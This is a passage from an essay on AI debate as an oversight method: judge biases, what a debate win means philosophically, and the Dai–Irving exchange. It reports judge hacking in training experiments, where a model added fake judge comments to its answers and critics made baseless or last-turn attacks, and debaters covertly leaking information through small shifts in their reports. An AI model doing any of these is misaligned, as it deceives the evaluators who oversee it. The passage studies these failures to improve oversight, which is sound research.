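The selection of questions matters too. Before any debate took place, the researchers dropped 155 of their 300 questions because at least one of the four models changed its stance when they rephrased the question. The remaining questions were therefore unusually stable. Even so, when the debaters spoke in turn, the judge was clearly biased towards the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

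### Style and blind spots

Liu and colleagues tested whether style alone can move a verdict. They rewrote one side's speeches in ways that might exploit a bias, such as adding jargon, fallacies or extra length, and left the other side's speeches and the facts of the story unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the shift did not come from the rewritten side being right more often.

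This probably overstates the effect of ordinary differences in style, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Still, a shift of 8.6 points could easily reverse a 52% majority. As a sixth change to the plan, the designer could rewrite the winner's speeches plainly and ask new judges to decide.

Control questions with known answers can also show which falsehoods a judge tends to accept. In the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues found that successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The judge's mistakes with randomly chosen pixels showed no clear pattern. Irving and colleagues thought the clustering probably came from a rule that let debaters reveal only bright pixels, because an honest debater couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to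 a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

A designer can look for similar clusters among the false answers that win control debates. If these are mostly the answers that take longest to explain, and "Cindy" also takes longer to defend than "Betty", a verdict for "Cindy" deserves less trust.

### Judge hacking

Training gives debaters many chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. A debater that learns to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes is said to be judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues studied this by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model had no opponent, its accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to add fake comments from the judge to its answers. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its answers contained one.

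Adding a critic that argued each solution was wrong prevented this. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6%, while a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between them.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. It still learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real or complex. The model that wrote the solutions also occasionally called a problem flawed. All the problems had known answers, so trained debaters may call a question defective just because the claim sometimes wins.

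Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues discuss the differences. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct ones with harsh and baseless objections. In some runs, it called a solution correct and then condemned it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The verdicts got worse, so a designer has to test them as well as the solutions.

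In these experiments, researchers detected judge hacking by comparing verdicts with correct answers, which indeterminate questions don't have. In a post about their paper, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger AI judge, kept out of training, in place of correct answers on tasks that are hard to check. That could expose crude tricks such as impersonation. But if the stronger judge also picks Cindy, it may be influenced by marks too. The designer can instead mix stories with known culprits into the training questions. If the judge starts getting those wrong, its other verdicts from the same stage of training are suspect.

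Kenton and colleagues also tried different starting points. When they told the model to give wrong answers, it began with much lower accuracy, but training brought it to about the same peak as before. We would hope to see this on questions with correct answers. But the critic also ended up quibbling in the same way whether it was told to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution. Several training runs may therefore agree because they reached the truth or because they exploit the same weakness in the judge.

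Looking at what the judge checked also helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debates could supply accurate rewards for training. A judge labelled solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles as right or wrong, with or without a critic. The critic improved the labels in three of five pairings of models. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, where it made no difference, the judge tended to count the critic's disagreement as evidence without checking its claims. In the debate about the students, the designer can look at whether the judge at least checked the marks.

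### Different ways to win the same debate

Comparing winners can miss a difference between debaters, because a debater may be able to win the same debate with many different transcripts. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It succeeds, but the evidence it picks also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes away with a belief about the cause, which nobody asked about.

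Their mathematical model shows how such hints can add up. A debater reports a long series of probabilities and shifts each one by a small amount $\Delta$, up or down depending on a hidden fact. If $\Delta$ is small enough, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But over $T$ rounds, the information revealed by the shifts grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until the judge could work out the hidden fact. A debater that halves the shift can compensate by using four times as many rounds.

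Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over the last $W$ reports, as well as the error in a single report. The smallest shift that the average can detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{W}$, so averaging over 100 reports makes the check about ten times as sensitive. It also makes more work for the judge. Because the check compares reports with human answers, it wouldn't catch a debater that reported everything accurately but was selective about which topics to raise.

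Indeterminate questions probably allow more of this, because the facts rule out fewer of the possible winning arguments. Suppose debaters from two training runs both win by arguing for Bali, but those from one run also recommend a particular airline in most of their transcripts. The percentages in the designer's table would be the same for both runs, so the designer should also compare what the transcripts mention.

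### What counted as a right answer

The experiments differ in what made an answer right and in whether the researchers trained the debaters or only gave existing models instructions.

| Study | Questions | What made an answer right | Debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Which digit an image shows | The image's label | Search programs |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Moral dilemmas and matters of opinion | Nothing | Instructed |
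| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Claims about COVID-19 | Experts' checks against journal articles | Instructed |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Programming and logic problems | Test cases or a hidden solution | Instructed |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Mathematics problems | A reference answer | Trained |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Scientific and technological developments | The researchers' own set of true and false statements | Instructed |
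| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Detective stories | The story's solution | Instructed |

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained debaters on questions known to have no answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used reading-comprehension questions with one correct option. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. The 2025 study of moral questions involved no training, so it can't show what debaters would learn from thousands of verdicts on such questions.

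The prediction that trained debaters will settle on whatever the judge favours is therefore still untested for indeterminate questions. The broken vase example would be enough for a first experiment. Researchers could write many versions of the story, some that establish who broke the vase and some that don't. They could then train one set of debaters with a judge who tends to suspect the first person named, and another set with a judge who tends to suspect the second. If the prediction is right, both sets will accuse the same person when the story establishes who did it, and different people when it doesn't.

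## What a win can be taken to mean

Suppose the tests show that Cindy wins with teachers who care most about marks and loses with the rest. "Who is the best student?" has no determinate answer, but the headteacher still has a transcript that ends in a win for Cindy and has to decide what to tell the parents. She could say that Cindy is the best student, that the judge would still pick Cindy after careful reflection, or only that the school chose fairly, or she could discard the verdict.

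### Winning makes the answer true

Logicians have a respectable theory, now called game-theoretical semantics, that defines truth in terms of winning an argument. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced it in 1968. Suppose Alice defends the sentence "Every student came top in some subject" and Bob attacks it. Bob picks a student, and Alice names a subject. Alice wins if the marks show that the student came top in that subject.

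The sentence is true if Alice has a winning strategy, meaning a plan that wins whatever Bob does, and false if Bob has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) warns that a win in a single play doesn't show whether the sentence is true. If a third student, Dev, came top in nothing, Bob can always win by picking Dev, so the sentence is false. It would still be false if Bob carelessly picked Cindy and lost.

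Bob chooses which half of an "and" sentence to test, Alice chooses which half of an "or" sentence to defend, and "not" makes them swap roles. For ordinary sentences built from "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", Hintikka's definition of truth agrees with Alfred Tarski's standard one, given a common assumption of set theory. The games for these sentences are finite and both players see every move, so one player always has a winning strategy and each sentence is either true or false.

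This is the best precedent for saying that a win makes "Cindy is the best student" true. The truth of the sentence about subjects consists entirely in Alice having a winning strategy. Debate has a similar structure, since in the 2018 theorem "yes" is correct when Alice has a statement to which Bob has no successful reply.

The trouble is that these games end differently from the debate about the students. Once Alice has named a subject, the marks settle who wins, and she doesn't have to persuade anyone. Sandu (2013), in *Games and Logic*, points out that the games presuppose meanings for the basic words. They define the truth of long sentences in terms of short ones, whose truth the facts have already settled. The debate ends with the claim "Marks matter more than improvement", which only the judge's disposition settles. If winning made the answer true, Cindy could stop being the best student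 just because a different teacher took over as judge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* discusses what a player achieves by winning a logical game. Hintikka's answer was that Alice is looking for an object while a hostile Nature tries to keep it from her. The entry argues that this is unconvincing because nothing in the game corresponds to looking, and suggests thinking of a winning strategy as a kind of proof. In a debate, Alice achieves a verdict in her favor, which proves something about the students only if the judge's last step rests on a fact about them.

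### Matching an unseen choice

Someone who still wants to define truth by winning can reply that the theory also allows for missing answers. In 1989, Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced independence-friendly logic, where a player may have to choose without knowing what the other player chose earlier. One of its sentences is

$$\forall x\,(\exists y/\forall x)\;\; x=y,$$

which means that for every object $x$ there is an object $y$, chosen independently of $x$, that is the same as $x$. In the game, Bob secretly picks an object and Alice has to pick the same one.

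If there is only one object, Alice can't fail, so the sentence is true. If there are two, $a$ and $b$, Bob can beat any plan of Alice's by picking the object she doesn't plan to pick. Bob has no winning strategy either, because Alice may happen to pick the same object he does. The sentence is therefore neither true nor false. This looks like a promising model of an indeterminate question, since it doesn't require stipulating a third truth value.

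The game still has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Suppose there are $n$ objects and Alice picks the $i$-th with probability $p_i$. These probabilities add up to one, so the smallest is at most $1/n$, and Bob can choose the object it belongs to. Alice can therefore guarantee herself $1/n$, by picking all the objects equally often, but no more. If Bob also picks evenly, any choice of hers matches his with probability $1/n$. Writing $q_j$ for Bob's probabilities, we get

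$$\max_{p}\min_{i}\, p_i \;=\; \frac1n \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{j}\, q_j .$$

Sevenster (2014), in *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications*, calls this the value of the sentence. A sentence has value 1 exactly when it is true and 0 exactly when it is false, which might suggest that the matching sentence, whose value with four objects is 1/4, is a quarter true.

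But the value falls from 1/2 to 1/100 when the number of objects rises from two to a hundred, simply because Bob has more objects to choose from. The value also depends heavily on what each player can see. *On existential declarations of independence in IF Logic* (Barbero, 2012) discusses a version in which Alice makes an extra choice before she tries to match Bob's object. We can think of her as a team of two. The first member sees Bob's object and picks one of her own, and the second then has to name Bob's. If the second member can't see either choice, the value is still $1/n$. If she can see her teammate's, the first member copies Bob's object and the second repeats it, so the sentence is true even though the objects are the same.

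The values don't behave like the probability of a hidden fact either. Sandu gives rules under which a sentence with value $v$ has a negation with value $1-v$, and an "or" sentence has the larger of the values of its two halves. With four objects, the matching sentence has value 1/4 and its negation 3/4, so "the sentence or its negation" has value 3/4, whereas its ordinary probability would be 1. Sandu leaves open whether these values are a new kind of probability, and Sevenster writes that nobody has yet given a coherent account of what they mean.

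So even in pure logic, where a fact settles the outcome of every play, a value between 0 and 1 seems to describe the players' chances in a particular game. Carol's 0.65 for "cat" is the same sort of number, but it also depends on her dispositions, so there is even less reason to read it as a degree of truth.

A win can make something true if people agree beforehand that it will. If the school defines "prizewinner" as the student the judge picks, Cindy becomes the prizewinner when the judge picks her, but that doesn't make her the best student.

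### The judge would agree after reflection

The headteacher could make a claim about the judge instead of the students. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell imagine a person who has learned to avoid their own biases, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as they like. The answer that person would give is their reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell suggest using such answers to define alignment, the goal of making AI systems do what people want, and they see debate as a way to approximate those answers.

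This replaces an indeterminate question with a related one that may have an answer. Perhaps nothing makes Bali better than Alaska, but there may be a fact about which trip the traveller would choose after learning everything relevant about both. Debate seems well suited to finding it, because each debater gains by mentioning whatever the traveller has overlooked. The claim also doesn't depend on moral facts. Irving and Askell say that objective goodness, if it exists, isn't yet available as a training target. A moral realist could accept all this and add that people may still be wrong however long they reflect.

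The safety case sketch by UK AISI relies on a similar idealisation. It describes a computation, too large to run, that would produce every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about every path through them. Debate is supposed to reach the same result with less computation. The sketch treats it as a separate claim that the results of this computation are mostly true. On an indeterminate question, debate could match the computation perfectly without any fact making the result true.

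But reflection may not lead to a single answer. Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans. They cite Robert Sugden's point that a person isn't a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone shell, so removing the errors may not uncover a fixed set of preferences.

For example, suppose a teacher has no favourite and starts with the weights at which Cindy and Betty tie, about 77% for marks and the rest for improvement. An argument for marks raises their weight by 6 points and an argument for improvement lowers it by 6, but the teacher gives an argument only half as much credence if it favours the student who is currently behind.

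| Order of the arguments | After the first | After the second | After hearing both again | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks, then improvement | 83% | 80% | 83% | Cindy |
| Improvement, then marks | 71% | 74% | 71% | Betty |

The teacher hears the same arguments in either order and ends up with a sincere opinion. More reflection of the same kind moves the two outcomes further apart. We could call the teacher's habit of discounting arguments a bias and try to remove it, but people also need a way to keep conclusions they reached for good reasons.

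Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to still disagree about which actions are good at reflective equilibrium, so a verdict from one teacher would at best predict what that teacher thinks. They also warn that debate may amplify a judge's weaknesses. For example, a judge who gladly accepts statements that confirm a prejudice could come out of a debate more prejudiced. They suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, though they call this only an intuition.

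These objections don't rule out the reading, because the school can partly test it. It could give several similar teachers the same arguments in different orders, with a few weeks to think. If nearly all of them settle on Cindy, the headteacher can reasonably say that teachers like these prefer Cindy after reflection. If they split according to the order they were given, there is probably no reflective answer that the verdict could match.

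### A fair way to choose

The school has only one prize, so the headteacher may prefer to say only that it chose fairly. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), sorted procedures by whether there is a right result that we can describe without mentioning the procedure. In a criminal trial there is, because the court should convict people only if they are guilty. No set of rules can ensure this, so Rawls called trials a case of imperfect procedural justice. If some procedure is sure to produce the right result, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the justice is perfect. In a fair lottery, no particular person ought to win, so the result is fair as long as the organisers followed the rules. Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

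A debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime resembles a trial, since the number has the same factors whatever the judge decides. If the question about the students has no determinate answer, a debate about it would have to resemble a lottery. This interpretation of the win is attractive because it requires us to claim so little. Both students get a hearing, and the school doesn't have to tell Betty's parents that it discovered something about her.

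However, a contest in persuasion doesn't easily meet the conditions for pure procedural justice, one of which is that there is no independent standard for the right result. If the school had announced in September that the prize was for improvement, giving it to Cindy would be a mistake, however fair the debate was.

The procedure also has to be fair to the people it affects. Swapping sides and reversing the turn order treats Alice and Bob alike, but they don't stand to win the prize. Suppose half the teachers pick Cindy in 65% of debates and the other half pick her in 35%. Whoever appoints the judge then largely decides Cindy's chances. Drawing the judge by lot would give her

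$$\tfrac12(0.65)+\tfrac12(0.35)=0.5,$$

the same as Betty. But it is the random draw that makes her chances equal, not the debate.

Rawls added that people must actually carry out the procedure. Nobody would give a prize to the person who would have won a lottery that was never held. Users of a trained system don't meet this requirement if they skip the debate and rely on the debaters' opening answers, which are only a forecast of how it would go. Even if the forecast is accurate, the school can't justify its choice by citing a debate that never took place.

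Newey (2012) goes further and concludes that none of Rawls's three types gives a satisfactory account of procedural justice. Imperfect procedural justice, for example, assumes that something other than procedures could be an authoritative source of justice. A designer doesn't need to settle this. For a school prize, it may be enough that both families know the rules beforehand, including how the school picks the judge, and accept them.

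If fairness is all we want, drawing lots between the students is simpler than holding a debate and harder to manipulate. Debate is still useful for deciding who should be in the draw. Suppose Dev has an average mark of 80 and has improved by 1, so he is behind both Cindy and Betty on marks and on improvement. A lottery among all three would give him a one-in-three chance. A debate can first establish that he is behind, which is a matter of fact, and the school can then draw lots between the other two.

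### No meaning at all

Perhaps the school should discard the verdict. On a question with no determinate answer, a win may reflect the judge, the turn order or luck in training, and parents who hear only that Cindy won will probably take the result as a finding. Irving and Askell think that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. If an AI system recognises that a question depends on a disagreement between people, it can choose an action that is reasonable on any of their views, or let people deliberate further. People can postpone a decision that might be catastrophic while they gather more information.

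Doing nothing isn't always an option. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who has to swerve left or right around an obstacle. In other cases waiting is possible but worse than any of the alternatives. Suppose both vacations will cost $200 more next week and the traveller already knows everything relevant about them. Booking Alaska next week is worse than booking it today, and the same is true of Bali. Neither trip is better than the other, but booking either one today is better than waiting. Postponing a decision between two immigration policies keeps the current policy, which may be worse than both.

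Still, having to choose doesn't give the verdict a meaning. The driver has no time for a debate, and if swerving left and right are equally safe, a win for "left" wouldn't make left safer. The traveller can toss a coin instead. Someone who discards the verdict can keep any facts the debaters established, such as how long expedited passport service takes.

A verdict may also be useful as a precedent. If the traveller sticks to the first verdict, they avoid swapping back and forth and ending up with the same trip at a higher price, though a coin toss would have set an equally good precedent.

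### Can human philosophical judgment withstand debate?

Verdicts on philosophical questions are harder to discard if AI systems need answers to those questions to act well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, discussed this problem with Geoffrey Irving in 2025 in the comments on UK AISI's sketch. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a Forethought interview with Fin Moorhouse, Dai discusses whether we must understand how philosophy works before we can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

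Dai's first concern was that debate would give human judges, or AI models that simulate them, unfamiliar kinds of questions. People generally deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for machine learning to imitate. A judge who meets one during training might give a confused answer or take a very long time to answer. A debater might also find an unusual argument that works on the judge much as a "jailbreak" works on a language model.

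Irving broadly agreed and suggested some remedies. One was to assume that people are usually right about familiar questions and to look for debate rules that give an uncertain result when the questions become too unfamiliar. Another was to formalise part of a subject. People could check the formal specification using questions they understand, and the debate could then rely on it instead of asking people about everything. He acknowledged that this requires some formal understanding of the philosophy involved, which may be hard to get.

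Dai didn't think this would work, because philosophy is slow and we can't quickly become confident that a formal theory is right. Dai said that in decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, a proposed solution had looked good at first and turned out to be flawed. Dai knew of no philosophical formalisation that had stood the test of time. Irving replied that both examples had stood it in the same way as Newton's physics, which is wrong but still useful across a wide range of cases.

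Dai then argued that human philosophy is path dependent, meaning that the conclusions people reach depend on which ideas they happened to accept earlier. Western philosophy split into analytic and continental traditions, and even within the analytic tradition philosophers confidently disagree and rarely change each other's minds. Dai hoped that humanity could still make progress if left to itself, but thought the process was fragile and probably couldn't withstand much outside pressure. Debate training would apply such pressure, because it rewards debaters for finding whatever persuades the judge.

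Dai also doubted the comparison with Newton. We know that our formal theories give wrong answers to some questions, but we can't say exactly where they are reliable. An AI that answered every physics question with Newton's theory would do disastrously, especially if it had adversaries.

In his fullest reply, Irving imagined a theory A that works only within limits, and a better theory B that the AIs have discovered but people can't verify, even with debate. People may still know roughly where A has been tested, such as the range of energies and distances in physics. A debater should find it easier to convince them that a question lies outside the tested range than to convince them of B. The debater could then win by arguing that A doesn't resolve the question. Irving pointed out that the limits of Newton's theory began to show long before relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it. He thought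 decision theory was in a similar position, since the older theories fail in known cases and several successors have been proposed, but none is a clear winner.

The drawback of this approach is that the AIs would know B but people couldn't use it. Irving thought that might be acceptable, unless success required perfect solutions, for instance because a competing AI used B to gain a decisive advantage. He also said he was not at all confident in this picture. He thought Dai's concerns were less likely to matter than Dai did, but described the probability as "not that low". Dai replied that decision theory was far more confusing than Irving's description suggested.

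The disagreement remained unresolved. Dai's argument about path dependence is strongest against the reading that a win shows what the judge would accept after reflection. If a teacher's final opinion depends on which argument came first, a skilled debater can determine that opinion by choosing the order. The history of disagreement among philosophers isn't conclusive evidence of path dependence, since people also disagree persistently about hard questions that have answers. But it does make it risky to assume that judges would agree after enough reflection.

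Irving's proposal may work better for indeterminate questions than for the ones he had in mind. Stopping at "A doesn't resolve this" means giving up an answer the AIs already have if B exists, but if no fact settles the question, there is no such answer and "unresolved" is the right place to stop. The comparison with physics is weaker for recognising a theory's limits. An anomaly in a planet's orbit can show that Newton's theory has failed, whatever anyone thinks of the theory. In philosophy, the evidence that a theory has failed is often that its results strike people as wrong, so a debater who can change what strikes the judge as wrong can also change where the limits seem to be.
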